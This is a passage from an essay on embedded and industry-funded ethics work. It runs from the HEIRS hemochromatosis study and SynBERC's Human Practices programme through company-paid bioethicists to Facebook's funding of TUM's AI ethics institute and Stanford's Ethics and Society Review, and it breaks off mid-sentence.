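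Twenty-four people reported a problem they blamed on their iron disorder. The researchers reached 17 of them by telephone and could verify only three cases. One person could not get long-term care insurance, one paid more for life insurance, and one got life insurance only after a doctor wrote a letter. All three had high iron levels but no relevant HFE variant, so even these were not cases of genetic discrimination. Nobody had a verified problem with health insurance or work.

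This is good evidence that discrimination was rare in the first year. Even if all seven people the researchers failed to reach had real problems, the total would be only 10 in 832, or about 1%. It is weaker evidence about later years. An earlier study had found problems among 20% of hemochromatosis patients, but those patients had known their diagnosis for an average of four and a half years and were already in treatment. Hall and colleagues also didn't know how many people had applied for new insurance during the year, and those who hadn't applied couldn't have been refused. The 832 people who responded were only 37% of the patients at risk.

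Laws where the study took place gave much stronger protection in health insurance and employment than in life or long-term care insurance, and all three verified cases involved life or long-term care insurance. Hall and colleagues recognized that the laws might be working, or that the problems they were meant to prevent might rarely happen anyway. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which Congress passed the next year, did not cover life or long-term care insurance.

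The funders also had some control over publication. NHLBI required contractors to submit each manuscript for review and approval four weeks before sending it to a journal. Hall and colleagues disclosed that the funders had helped design and conduct the study and had approved the paper, but had taken no direct part in the analysis or writing. Nothing suggests that officials blocked any ethics paper, but they had the power to do so, which NIH's ordinary grant-holders would have found unusual.

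### Advice against screening, and where it came from

American doctors did not start screening everyone for the gene. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel, advises them on which preventive tests to offer. In August 2006, it recommended against genetic screening of the general population because it had concluded that the potential harms outweighed the potential benefits (USPSTF 2006).

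Karabin and colleagues credit HEIRS with this outcome and say that the embedded ethics research helped inform it. If so, it would be strong evidence against their view that embedding weakened the ethicists, because a study funded partly by an institute that wanted genomics used in the clinic would have led to advice against using a genetic test there.

The dates make the strong version of this claim hard to accept. The task force relied on *Screening for hereditary hemochromatosis* (Whitlock, Garlitz and colleagues, 2006), a review of research up to February 2005. In May 2005 American Medical News (2005) reported that the first HEIRS paper had just appeared and that most organisations, including the CDC, already advised against general genetic screening. The task force's statement cites no HEIRS paper. HEIRS had a better chance of influencing the American College of Physicians, which was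 still debating its policy that May, but the college decided only that there was too little evidence to recommend for or against screening with iron tests.

The task force's reasons were mostly medical. It thought that few people with two copies of C282Y became ill, though the exact share was unknown. Whitlock and colleagues estimated that between 10% and 33% eventually develop disease, while another study the task force cited had found that 99% had no symptoms. No controlled study had shown that early treatment worked better than waiting. The task force also listed ethical concerns, including that a positive test could make people harder to insure. The HEIRS ethicists' main finding was reassuring on that point, but it was published 14 months too late to influence the task force.

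The outcome does not refute Karabin and colleagues, because an outside panel rejected screening, mainly on medical evidence, and the embedded ethicists' best-known result would, if anything, have made screening look safer. The survey results showed wide acceptance of screening and little discrimination, which the scientists running HEIRS took as support for expanding the use of genomics in medicine.

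Still, Karabin and colleagues go too far in treating the ethics work as a way of advancing genomics. The purpose of the whole study was to find out whether to screen. If a fifth of the patients had lost their insurance, the same survey would have been a strong argument against screening. The ethicists had a fair chance to report unfavorable findings on the subjects NHLBI had listed, but much less chance to raise others, such as whether screening was a sensible use of public money. The people at the 1997 workshop probably had more influence than anyone who later joined the team, because they spoke before the contract existed.

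The medical argument continues. USPSTF's *Hemochromatosis* page now warns that the old evidence may be out of date, and the task force has decided not to review it. Delatycki and Allen (2024), in *Population Screening for Hereditary Haemochromatosis*, argue for screening again, partly because treatment is simple and the blood doctors remove can generally go to other patients.

### From a model to a requirement

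In 2000, before the first patient gave blood, the genome institute declared HEIRS a model for later studies. Two large research networks then adopted the arrangement. Electronic Medical Records and Genomics (eMERGE), which ran from 2007 to 2023, linked genetic data to patients' records. Clinical Sequencing Evidence-Generating Research (CSER), which ran from 2011 to 2023, studied the use of DNA sequencing in patient care. The institute now often requires an ethics team in its calls for large collaborative projects.

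Karabin and colleagues attribute this growth to the institute's needs at the time. The genome project had been expensive, and NIH was under pressure to show that it improved people's health. Too few patients from ethnic minorities were taking part in genetic studies, which threatened the promise that everyone would benefit. Ethicists inside the studies could help with recruitment and deal with problems as they came up. The sociologist Simon Outram and his co-authors call this position "peculiar and uncomfortable" because the ethicists must both help genomic medicine succeed and examine its wider effects on society.

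Congress has also required this kind of integration by law outside genetics. In 2003 it required the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme for engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, to integrate research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with its technical research. In 2022 it required a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF) to include ethical and social considerations in funding proposals. These requirements bring ethicists into technical programmes but don't by themselves give them any authority there.

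### Human Practices at SynBERC

By then, NSF had required at least one biology centre to include an ethics component as a condition of funding. The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) began in 2006 as a five-year project of five universities, led from Berkeley by the chemist Jay Keasling. Synthetic biologists want to make biology a branch of engineering by designing organisms from standard parts. Keasling's laboratory had already altered yeast and bacteria so that they could supply artemisinin, a malaria drug that otherwise comes from a plant. Researchers at MIT were building a catalogue of biological parts that anyone could order.

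Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, led the ethics component, and Gaymon Bennett directed its ethics module. They named the component Human Practices because the usual phrase, "ethical and social consequences", implies that the science comes first and society deals with the results. People called the approach "post-ELSI", meaning that social scientists would work alongside biologists while the research was still taking shape.

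Rabinow and Bennett (2007), in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, criticised the alternatives to placing ethicists inside research teams. Research ethics boards check a study before it starts, ELSI programmes study its effects afterwards, and commissions disband once they have published a report. They were especially critical of the President's Council on Bioethics under Leon Kass, which tried to define what is valuable in human life first and then judge each science by that standard. All of these approaches depend on someone being able to identify the important problems without being involved in the research, which Rabinow and Bennett thought was impossible in a field as new as synthetic biology.

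They proposed three principles instead:

- *Emergence*: new combinations of science, money and politics create problems that nobody can predict from the parts, so ethicists have to watch them form.
- *Flourishing*: the test of a project is whether it helps people to live well, which is a wider question than whether it breaks a rule.
- *Remediation*: when the work runs into a difficulty, ethicists should turn it into a problem clear enough for people to solve.

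Rabinow and Bennett wanted the biologists to do more than accept advice or submit to oversight. They wanted "reflection on and adjustment of basic work habits" from everyone involved, and hoped to redirect scientific and economic decisions while these could still be changed.

Rabinow and Bennett's two main examples were drug resistance and security. Some people worried that cheap artemisinin would lead doctors to overuse it, and that the malaria parasite would become resistant. According to Rabinow and Bennett, the biologists accepted this and tried to design for treatments that combine several drugs. Rabinow and Bennett wanted to see more changes of this kind, though they don't claim that their own group brought this one about. The security concern was that machines could make longer stretches of DNA more cheaply every year, which would also help anyone who wanted to make a dangerous virus.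 Biologists tended to treat this as a safety problem with a technical solution. Rabinow and Bennett answered that no technical safeguard could deal with terrorists, or with instructions that spread over the internet.

Human Practices was formally one of SynBERC's four research programmes, beside Parts, Devices and Chassis (the cells that would carry the new parts), and Rabinow and Bennett called it "co-equal". But their founding paper describes no power to delay or stop a project, and no budget protected from the centre's leaders. The genome project, by contrast, had reserved 5% of its budget for ethics research.

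### How the collaboration ended

The collaboration ended badly. *Designing Human Practices*, Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book, describes biologists who met their concerns with dismissal, lack of interest and sometimes open hostility. Rabinow was removed as head of the programme, a decision that Sharp (2012) calls "mysterious and largely unexplained" in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a sympathetic review for the Center for Genetics and Society. Rabinow had also complained in the *New York Times* that "it had begun to worry me how profoundly irresponsible these guys are", giving the example that someone could modify a virus and release it on an aeroplane or in the subway.

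Balmer and Bulpin, two British social scientists who reviewed the book for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, give a fuller summary of why its authors thought they had failed. Others at the centre kept expecting ordinary ELSI work, which Human Practices had refused to do from the start. Personal stubbornness also contributed, as did the way the centre divided its money, arguments over standard biological parts, and how NSF managed the funding.

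This is mostly one side's account, and the biologists' position also had some merit. Balmer and Bulpin admire the project, but they warn that the book is dense and demands knowledge of many earlier papers. They also think Rabinow and Bennett ignored much of what other scholars of science had written on the same problems. The 2007 paper has a similar fault. It calls an ethical method "equipment", in a sense borrowed from the philosopher Michel Foucault, but leaves open what form the equipment will take, so a biologist could reasonably have asked what to do differently in the lab.

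Leadership passed to Drew Endy, a bioengineer and one of the centre's original scientists, whom Rabinow and Bennett had thanked in their 2007 paper. By 2013 the name no longer included the word "Human". Palmer and Endy, in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, describe a "Practices Thrust" meant to evaluate and guide "best practices and policies". It trained researchers in safety, security and intellectual property, and asked them which parts of the wider context of their work interested or worried them. Palmer and Endy also planned to measure how well the training worked. They do not mention the change of leadership.

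The new programme was easier to use and required less of the scientists. It may well have improved safety more than its predecessor did, since researchers can apply security training the same day they receive it. But the centre lost an outsider with the standing to question its plans. Endy was a leading advocate of the approach that Human Practices was meant to examine.

### Who could say no

The three arrangements gave the ethicists very different jobs:

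| | HEIRS | SynBERC under Rabinow | SynBERC under Endy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the questions | The funders, before hiring anyone | The anthropologists | Largely the centre's own researchers |
| Who judged the work | A steering committee and NHLBI | The centre and NSF | The centre, partly through its own evaluations |
| Could the ethicists stop research? | No | No | No sign that they could |

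In HEIRS, ethics counted for little even in the choice of contractors. Reviewers scored each bid out of 100, with up to 40 points for recruiting a representative sample of patients and up to 20 for knowledge of ethics and several kinds of medical expertise combined. The winning teams' lead scientists sat on the steering committee with an NHLBI official, and the ethicists had a subcommittee. A separate safety board could advise against going ahead, but NHLBI appointed its members.

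Rabinow was freer to choose his questions than the ethicists in HEIRS, but he had less protection when people disliked them. The HEIRS contract set out what the ethicists had to deliver and when, so they could finish their work even if the scientists weren't enthusiastic about it. Human Practices needed the scientists' enthusiasm every day, because its purpose was to change what they did. Its members could say that work should not proceed, but nobody had to follow their advice.

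Rabinow's professorship at Berkeley did not depend on the centre, and he and Bennett were free to publish a book about what had gone wrong. A company employee in his position might have lost both the job and the freedom to publish. But the book caused problems. Balmer and Bulpin report that some synthetic biologists called it deliberately obscure and others an "undignified airing of dirty laundry". Rabinow's name became shorthand among scientists for what they feared from social scientists, which made it harder for others to set up collaborations.

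## Bioethicists paid by drug and biotechnology companies

Public money paid for the ethicists in HEIRS and at SynBERC. In the 1990s, drug and biotechnology companies began to pay bioethicists directly. Bioethicists study moral questions in medicine and biology, and many trained as philosophers, lawyers or theologians. Some took consulting fees or seats on company advisory boards, and others worked at university centres that companies supported with gifts. A company that buys advice normally chooses the adviser and the question, and it can often keep the answer confidential.

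### Fees, boards and gifts

*Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (Brian, 2012), a dissertation based on interviews with board members and company staff, traces the first company ethics board to the drug company SmithKline Beecham, which set it up in the mid-1990s while expanding into genetics. Within a few years the practice had spread. Arthur Caplan, who ran the bioethics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told MIT Technology Review, "Everywhere I turn, I see companies setting up ethics advisory boards." Caplan had helped Pfizer decide how to market Viagra, and he advised the gene-sequencing company Celera.

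Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota's bioethics centre, became the best-known critic of these arrangements. In *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), he reported that SmithKline Beecham gave Stanford's ethics centre $1 million for a genetics programme, and that the foundation of the drug company Aventis gave the Midwest Bioethics Center $587,870 for a "Research Integrity Project". In The Scientist's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*, the Midwest centre's president called the grant "the best example of altruism". The article put the centre's private donations at $2 million a year, so the grant was worth more than a quarter of a normal year's giving. Individual bioethicists charged by the hour to attend meetings and review research plans, and one firm that matched academics with businesses offered Elliott $175 for each question he answered.

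Nobody knows what share of bioethicists take company money. Mark Frankel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed companies and ethicists about consulting, and in 2008 published results from 11 companies and 21 ethicists. Brian gives no response rate but says that few people returned the survey. The ethicists charged $150 an hour on average, or between $200 and $1,000 a day, and very few worked for free. These figures give some idea of fees but don't show how common the work is.

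Also in 2008, the bioethicist Richard Sharp and three colleagues examined 460 research reports published in bioethics journals between 1990 and 2004. Only five acknowledged industry funding, and Sharp's team concluded that the evidence did not support fears of a corporate takeover. De Vries and Keirns replied in *Does Money Make Bioethics go 'Round?* that the count covered only studies that collected data. Nearly 95% of the articles in those journals were of other kinds, mostly moral argument, and a lot of consulting never leads to an article.

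The count also depended on authors volunteering the information. In June 2002 the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, looked for published disclosure rules at 53 bioethics journals and found them at two. Only one of the 89 bioethics organisations it checked, Caplan's centre, had a policy on outside funding and conflicts of interest on its website. Many authors in Sharp's sample had probably never had to say who paid them.

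### Geron's board on embryonic stem cells

Geron, a biotechnology company in California, paid for work at three American universities to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue in the body. Scientists obtained the cells by destroying embryos, so Geron's executives expected a public fight. According to Eaton, Farquharson and Ozawa (2004), in *Geron Corporation and the Role of Ethics Advice*, senior managers suggested an outside board to judge the research's methods and goals. Thomas Okarma, the vice president for research and development, set up the board in 1998. That November, scientists announced that they had isolated the cells.

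The board's members could publish, at least when their conclusion suited the company. Lebacqz, Mendiola and colleagues (1999), writing openly as members of Geron's board, published *Research with Human Embryonic Stem Cells* that March in the *Hastings Center Report*, one of the field's leading journals. All five agreed that such research could be ethical, and they discussed the conditions it would have to meet.

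It is less clear whether Geron paid them. Christianity Today's *Wanna Buy a Bioethicist?*, which relies on a 1999 trade article, says that boards like Geron's began with unpaid theologians and that some later advisers elsewhere earned up to $100,000 a year in company stock. But a 2005 essay by Elliott, which BioEdge summarised, described articles on the ethics of stem-cell research as funded by Geron. Both may be right, since Geron could have started paying its advisers later.

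None of these accounts records a disagreement between the board and the company. Perhaps the five members considered the research carefully and agreed because it was ethical. But Americans were bitterly divided over embryo research at the time, so the unanimity probably also partly reflects who was on the board. De Vries and Keirns quote Michael West, who founded Geron and later ran another stem cell company, as saying that ethics has no ground rules of the kind accountants have, and that "It all depends on who you pick."

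Geron also controlled the board's future. The company soon acquired the ability to clone animals, which raised the prospect of cloned human embryos, and Okarma assessed how well the board had worked and whether to change its mandate and structure.

### Lilly's gift to the Hastings Center

The Hastings Center, an independent bioethics institute in New York State, publishes the *Hastings Center Report*. The drug company Eli Lilly was the center's largest annual corporate donor, giving $25,000 a year. Lilly commissioned no work with this money, and the journal's editors could print what they liked.

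In 2000 the bioethicist Carl Elliott helped put together a special issue of the Hastings Center Report on Prozac, Eli Lilly's antidepressant. Several contributors worried that doctors were prescribing antidepressants to people who were not clinically depressed. The psychiatrist David Healy went further, arguing that manufacturers were selling psychiatric illnesses in order to sell drugs. Lilly then withdrew its annual gift to the Hastings Center, citing the special issue and criticizing Healy's article in particular.

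The editors had kept their independence but lost $25,000 a year. Elliott reports that some bioethicists found this encouraging, while others thought it showed the problem, because a centre that faces the same choice often enough will eventually choose the money. One case could not settle the matter, and nobody sees the articles that editors decide not to commission, which would be better evidence.

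Healy had testified as an expert witness against Lilly and other drug companies, in lawsuits over suicides and killings by people taking antidepressants, and his article did not say so. Elliott had mentioned the testimony in his own account, but James Coyne of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (*American Journal of Bioethics*, 2005) that readers of Healy's article should have known. In October 2001 Gregory Kaebnick, the new editor of the journal that published the article, told Coyne that the journal had had no official conflict-of-interest policy when it considered it, and that this case had spurred the journal to adopt one. He added that Healy's role would not have disqualified the article. But the journal did not tell its readers about the testimony, and it declined Coyne's offer of a letter about it.

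Coyne's tone is hostile, and he had a quarrel with Elliott and the journal, but his main point is sound. An expert witness against a company also has a financial interest, which journal editors will miss if they worry only about corporate money.

Healy also lost a job offer from a psychiatric centre in Toronto after a talk there in November 2000. The centre had received $1.5 million from Lilly, and Elliott wrote that it was impossible to know whether the money had affected the centre's decision. Healy later accepted a legal settlement and said that drug companies had played no part in the decision.

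### An editor's job at Celltex

Glenn McGee founded the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 1999 and built it into the most cited journal in the field. In 2002 he co-wrote an editorial there revealing that Healy had failed to disclose a relevant company tie in a commentary for the journal. The editorial called for stricter rules.

In December 2011, while still editor-in-chief, McGee became president for ethics and strategic initiatives at Celltex Therapeutics, a Houston company. Celltex was involved in supplying customers with stem-cell treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved. *Editor's Move Sparks Backlash* (Cyranoski, 2012) quotes the company's description of the job, which included ensuring that its work "will meet the highest ethical standards". So McGee had to judge the company's conduct, and his title suggests he also helped plan its business.

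The journal did not announce McGee's move to Celltex at once, and word leaked out, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Second Editor Leaves Ethics Journal in Less Than a Year*. By 10 February 2012, the bioethicist Leigh Turner was calling on the journal's whole editorial board to resign (Shanks, 2012, *Unethical Bioethicists?*). Celltex announced the appointment three days later. McGee had said he would give up the journal on 1 March, but he left it in February and resigned from Celltex on 28 February, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced.

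McGee's critics objected to his holding both posts, since he could influence what bioethicists read about stem-cell treatments while working for a company that sold them. These reports contain no accusation that he slanted an editorial decision in the company's favour.

McGee promised "timely, lengthy, pointed comments" when he resigned, but it is unclear from reports at the time whether he had disagreed with Celltex about anything. In March, *Celltex Muscles Ethics Professor For Contacting FDA* (Silverman, 2012) described how the company had pressured an academic who took concerns to the regulator. In April the FDA issued a report criticizing Celltex over health and safety. Three months would have been very little time for anyone to fix those problems from inside the company.

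### Watchdogs and show dogs

Elliott thinks a bioethicist on a company's payroll cannot be a watchdog over it, however honest the person is. He compares the ethicist to a policeman who takes a driver's money and then writes the speeding ticket anyway. The policeman has still accepted a bribe, even though it had no effect. In his view, bioethicists, like judges, need the public to trust that they have no financial stake in the outcome, and judges' salaries do not come from litigants.

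Defenders had a different comparison. Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics programme at the Wharton business school, likened ethics consultants to outside accountants, who take fees from the companies they audit and stay honest because they need a good reputation. Elliott answered that other accountants can check an audit. Ethicists disagree about almost everything and may change their minds at any time, so nobody can tell a consultant who found a better argument from one who found a better client. (The accountants did not prove a very reassuring comparison anyway. Enron collapsed a few months after Elliott's article appeared, and its auditor soon followed.)

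If outsiders can't check an ethicist's advice, a company gains from having the ethicist even if it ignores the advice. That is why Elliott says consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". He wrote in the London Review of Books in 2002 that companies preferred to hire influential people, such as journal editors, heads of centres and members of national committees. He compared the result to the capture of regulators who depend on an industry for money, career advancement or respect. He also said he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticised the industry paying for it.

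That last observation is one man's reading, not a survey result. The policeman argument is harder to answer because it does not require proof that money changed anyone's opinion. But it applies only to ethicists whom the public relies on as neutral judges. Someone who openly advises a company, as its lawyers do, has not promised to be neutral. Elliott accepts this, but objects that the same people also teach students, edit journals and comment on the news, where audiences assume they are independent.

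In the *Hastings Center Report* in 2004, the sociologists Raymond De Vries and Charles Bosk worried less about individual integrity than about who chooses the questions. They distinguished bioethics *in* business, where a company pays for advice on a problem it has identified, from bioethics *of* business, where scholars study an industry's practices in their social and historical setting. A consultant does the first kind and so doesn't answer questions the company hasn't asked. De Vries and Bosk also expected consultants to become loyal to a company, because being trusted with its secrets would make them feel indebted. They thought a consultant ought to look critically at the hand that feeds them and "maybe, on occasion, take a bite", which few people are inclined to do.

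After a newspaper reported that Lilly was using homeless people in drug trials, the company hired a small team of ethicists to investigate, and they published a paper on the subject. Two of them stayed on as regular consultants. The question they were given was narrow. De Vries and Keirns describe the task as defining the ethical use of homeless people in early trials, whereas a scholar of the industry might have started by asking why the trials attracted homeless people. De Vries and Keirns also mention company-backed advisory boards on rationing medical care that supported the use of a sepsis drug costing $6,000 to $10,000 per patient. Rationing is a legitimate subject for ethicists, but it is also the subject a company with an expensive drug would choose.

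Companies can choose the ethicist as well as the question. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, calls it "cherry picking" when a company searches the published literature for an ethicist who already agrees with its plans, then asks for an opinion. The ethicist answers honestly and may never learn why the company called. This is industrial selection again, applied to moral views instead of laboratory methods. It may be easier in ethics, because no experiment will show that the chosen expert was wrong. Rasmussen doubts that there is a good remedy. Making companies hire ethicists who oppose them might produce only constant disagreement.

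### Why companies might need the advice

Many bioethicists disagreed with their critics and thought it would be a mistake to turn companies away. Caplan told the *New York Times* that "a bioethics that is disconnected from industry is a bioethics that flies blind". Bioethicists had spent years urging companies to take ethics seriously, and companies were now asking for help. Industry also spends more on biomedical research than the US government does, and makes many decisions long before regulators or journalists hear about them.

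SmithKline Beecham never publicised its ethics board. This does not fit the show-dog theory well, because a company that only wanted to improve its image would presumably have told the public. The members discussed broad questions about genetics with scientists and executives and had no power over research. Around that time the company decided against developing genetic tests for conditions that had no decent treatment. Brian could not establish whether the board influenced this decision, and had to rely heavily on the executive who created the board.

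Advanced Cell Technology, the company West ran after Geron, set up an unpaid board in 2000. Its members could not veto research, but they were free to criticise the company publicly if it ignored them. This right is useful because a consultant who has signed a confidentiality agreement can usually only resign.

Frankel's survey gives the replies some further support. Ten of the 11 companies said they had incorporated ethicists' advice into company policy. But a third of the ethicists did not know whether or how companies had used their advice. Frankel himself was a paid member of an ethics group at the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, and he told Brian that he didn't know what the company did with the group's advice either.

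Laurie Zoloth, who sat on Geron's board, defended payment in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*. She pointed out that hospitals pay for ethics advice too, and that "all money comes from somewhere". She thought access to powerful people and secret knowledge could be as tempting as a fee, so working for free would not solve the problem. Her safeguards were to disclose one's clients, never to work alone, and to remember that an adviser is responsible to society as well as the company.

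Zoloth is right about access, but that makes the problem larger. If prestige can bias an adviser as money can, unpaid boards need watching too, and a rule about fees will not be enough.

Rasmussen thinks outright fraud is unlikely, because an ethicist's favourable opinion is not worth enough to a company to risk a scandal, and that the FDA is patients' main protection. She thinks the most likely harm is to the profession, which could lose public trust even if every consultant behaved well. Her argument is plausible for approved drugs but less reassuring for a company like Celltex, which was selling treatments without the FDA's approval.

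### The 2002 task force and its rules

According to Elliott, the two main American bioethics societies assembled a task force in 2001 to deal with the growing embarrassment. The task force published its conclusions in *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002), but neither society endorsed them.

Brody and colleagues assumed that companies should be encouraged to seek ethics advice. They set out to identify the risks to a consultant's independence and suggest ways to manage them. They considered ethics consultation "as deserving of compensation as other types of expertise" and saw no reason for rich companies to get it for free. According to Elliott, they also approved of bioethicists advertising their services. Brian notes that they raised many issues for consultants to consider but never called any activity unacceptable.

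The task force also set a poor example on disclosure. Brian says seven of its ten members had consulted for drug or biotechnology companies, and Elliott says eight had done the kinds of work the report covered. According to Elliott, they "felt no need" to name their clients or say how much they had earned, although the journal's new policy asked for this. Some of the ties were public anyway, because Zoloth and Caplan were members. In *Who will watch the watchers?* (2002), a commentary printed alongside the report, Stuart Youngner and Robert Arnold called the report a "'how-to' manual for a new guild".

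Managing conflicts of interest without forbidding any would have had different results in each of the three episodes. Geron would have easily met this standard because its advisers worked as a group, named the company and published their reasoning, which is most of what Zoloth asked for. But these measures don't address Geron's choice of advisers, which may have determined their conclusions in advance.

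Rules for consultants would not have helped the Hastings Center, because Lilly was a donor, not a client. The special issue was protected by editors who were willing to lose the money. Disclosure would have helped readers judge Healy, but only if it was informative. In a later article Healy listed 16 company names, including Lilly's, and Coyne complained that readers could not tell which ties were large, recent or relevant. Elliott, who agrees with Coyne on little else, makes much the same complaint about disclosures that leave out the sums. In its more recent *Division of Medical Ethics Disclosure Policy*, NYU Langone Health partly addresses this complaint by asking researchers to describe the nature of each relationship worth $500 or more.

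Managing the conflict of interest fails most clearly in the Celltex case. Earlier disclosure of McGee's two jobs would have spared the journal some embarrassment, but people still objected to his holding both once they knew. The remedy was a flat rule that nobody may edit a bioethics journal while working for a company whose products the journal may discuss. Brody and colleagues did not write rules of that kind.

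De Vries and Bosk proposed that government agencies, private foundations and companies all pay into a common pool, which scholars would use to study an industry without depending on any one funder. A pool would have protected the Hastings Center, because Lilly could not have withdrawn its support from a single journal. It would also let researchers ask questions that no company would pay for. But it would be little use to a company that needs confidential advice quickly about an unannounced project, which is the kind of advice the defenders of consulting most want to preserve.

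## Ethics schemes in university AI research at Munich and Stanford

Eli Lilly could stop its annual gift to the Hastings Center whenever it liked, and eventually did. In January 2019 Facebook promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI). Facebook, the university and the Bavarian government called the institute independent, but according to later press reports, Facebook had kept a similar right to stop its funding and a say in who ran the institute. A year later Stanford University instead gave a panel of professors some control over grants for AI research. Researchers could not receive the grants until they had discussed their project's risks to society with the panel.

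### What Facebook and the university promised

Facebook's director of applied machine learning, Quiñonero Candela (2019), announced the institute in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*. He wrote that Christoph Lütge, TUM's professor of business ethics, would head it and that Facebook looked forward to offering "an industry perspective on academic research proposals", which sounded like a role in choosing the research questions.

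In *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence...*, Williams (2019) asked Facebook and the university about the institute's independence. Facebook's spokesperson said the institute would not have to report to the company about which work it chose or published. The university's spokesperson said that researchers could ignore Facebook's guidance and that the company would have no seat on the advisory boards.

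Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked how the university would secure the institute's independence. The state's science ministry replied that Facebook had set no requirements, that the institute was completely free in its research and teaching, and that the company could not influence it. The exchange appears in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 23. Januar 2019* (2019).

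In July Osgyan asked for the wording of the contract. The ministry answered that it did not have the exact text but repeated, relying on what TUM had told it, that influence was ruled out (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019). In February the federal government had told left-wing members of the national parliament that it had no information about the agreement and that protecting academic freedom was the university's job (Deutscher Bundestag, *Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence an der TU München*, 2019).

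When the institute opened that October, the donation was still officially unconditional, according to AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019).

### What the contract reportedly allowed

*How Big Tech Charms and Bullies European Politicians, Journalists and Academics*, by Kayser-Bril, reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung found Facebook could withhold the money from one year to the next if it disliked the institute's personnel. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen University, called the contract secret and telling in another newspaper, Der Tagesspiegel. The university needed Facebook's prior written approval to change the director.

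On these terms, the five-year grant was closer to a one-year grant of about $1.5 million that Facebook could renew four times.

Most of the public promises could still be true. They concerned what the institute studied and published, and the press reports do not say that the contract gave Facebook power over either. The company's reported rights concerned money and the director's job. But Facebook's reported right to approve a new director was a condition, so it was wrong to describe the gift as having none.

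The director also helped choose the institute's research projects. According to IEAI's *Governance* page, a committee of three TUM professors decided on projects, and one of them was Lütge, whom the university could not replace without Facebook's consent. An outside advisory board evaluated the institute's work and made recommendations. The university had described a stronger board in IEAI's *TUM convenes advisory board of the Institute for Ethics in AI*, where its six independent experts were to be "centrally involved" in selecting projects.

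There is no report that Facebook ever used these rights, but it might not have needed to. Kayser-Bril gives the example of Miller McClintock, the leading American expert on road traffic in the early 1920s, who wanted to limit the use of cars and was short of money. In 1925 the carmaker Studebaker offered to pay for a traffic research bureau with McClintock as director. Studebaker probably never interfered in his research, but he soon began to argue for more and larger roads. Lütge was in a much safer position than McClintock because he had held an endowed professorship at TUM since 2010. Anyone whose post or project depended on the institute's yearly payment had more reason to worry.

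### What the institute studied

The first projects ranged from self-driving vehicles to regulation. In a later round, the IEAI awarded more than €1.3 million over three years to seven projects, on subjects including education, the law, mining, city infrastructure and the effect of AI on behaviour. The legal scholar Julia Powles had told Williams that some of the hardest ethical problems in AI lay with Facebook itself, whose business she described as targeting people based on surveillance. The subjects listed for the later round did not include social media or advertising, though the project on behaviour may have touched on them.

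This is limited evidence, because one round of grants is a small sample and engineers in Munich would probably want to study cars and cities whoever was paying.

*How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021) reports that staff at several institutes with funding from technology companies also said they felt no pressure to treat their funders leniently.

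One anonymous academic at such an institute told Clarke and colleagues that companies looked for uncritical scholars who perhaps already shared their views, then cultivated them to "amplify the criticism they prefer". That would be industrial selection, and it fits the denials, because scholars chosen for views they already hold would feel no pressure. But this is one person's impression, and it was not specifically about Munich.

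Facebook benefited before the institute had done any research. Chris Köver argued in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* ("Why Facebook is funding an ethics institute in Munich") that the company had bought a fairly cheap image campaign, since much of the German press reported its commitment to ethics. Lütge called the arrangement a "win-win situation".

The five-year pledge should have run out around 2024. The IEAI still exists and now reports support from companies, research agencies, TUM and the Bavarian government. It lists Meta, formerly Facebook, among its "past and current" supporters, alongside Fujitsu, IBM, the insurer Munich Re and the German research ministry. The wording does not make clear whether Meta still pays. Having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to close the institute, though some of them also sell AI.

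### An ethicist on the development team

Another group at TUM proposed a different approach to AI ethics, in which ethicists join the teams that build AI systems. Stuart McLennan, the medical ethicist Alena Buyx and colleagues described it in 2020 in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*. That the group shared a university with the IEAI is not evidence that Facebook funded its work. The group included ethicists, engineers and social scientists, and much of its later work concerned medicine.

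The ethicist joins at the start and stays throughout development. When a team building software to detect skin cancer chooses its training images, for example, the ethicist can ask whether enough of them show dark skin. An ethicist who arrives after the software is finished can only report that it works badly for some patients, and the team may then have to collect new images and train it again.

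The method relies on persuasion, because ethicists can raise a problem and help to solve it, but the project's leader decides what to build. The anthropologists at SynBERC were in much the same position, and their collaboration with the biologists broke down.

In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe how this can go wrong in AI. Their example, loosely based on other scholars' work, is a doctoral student called Adam, who joins a team that includes a large technology firm and government representatives. The team tells him it will put his ethical recommendations directly into practice. Once the project starts, his colleagues challenge his arguments and set them aside, or ignore them.

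Ethics work can also start too late. In a comment under the same article, the ethicist Paula Boddington recalled taking a job on a European genomics project almost 20 years earlier. The research was already under way when she arrived, and there was basically nothing for her to do. She thought the project had included an ethics post to improve its chances of funding.

### Stanford's condition on grants

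American universities already have ethics boards that review research on people for risks to the participants. Under federal rules, the boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A project could therefore pass review even if its results would help a government track its critics.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review was meant to fill this gap. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, describe its first year in *ESR* (2021). They worked with a large grant programme at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence:

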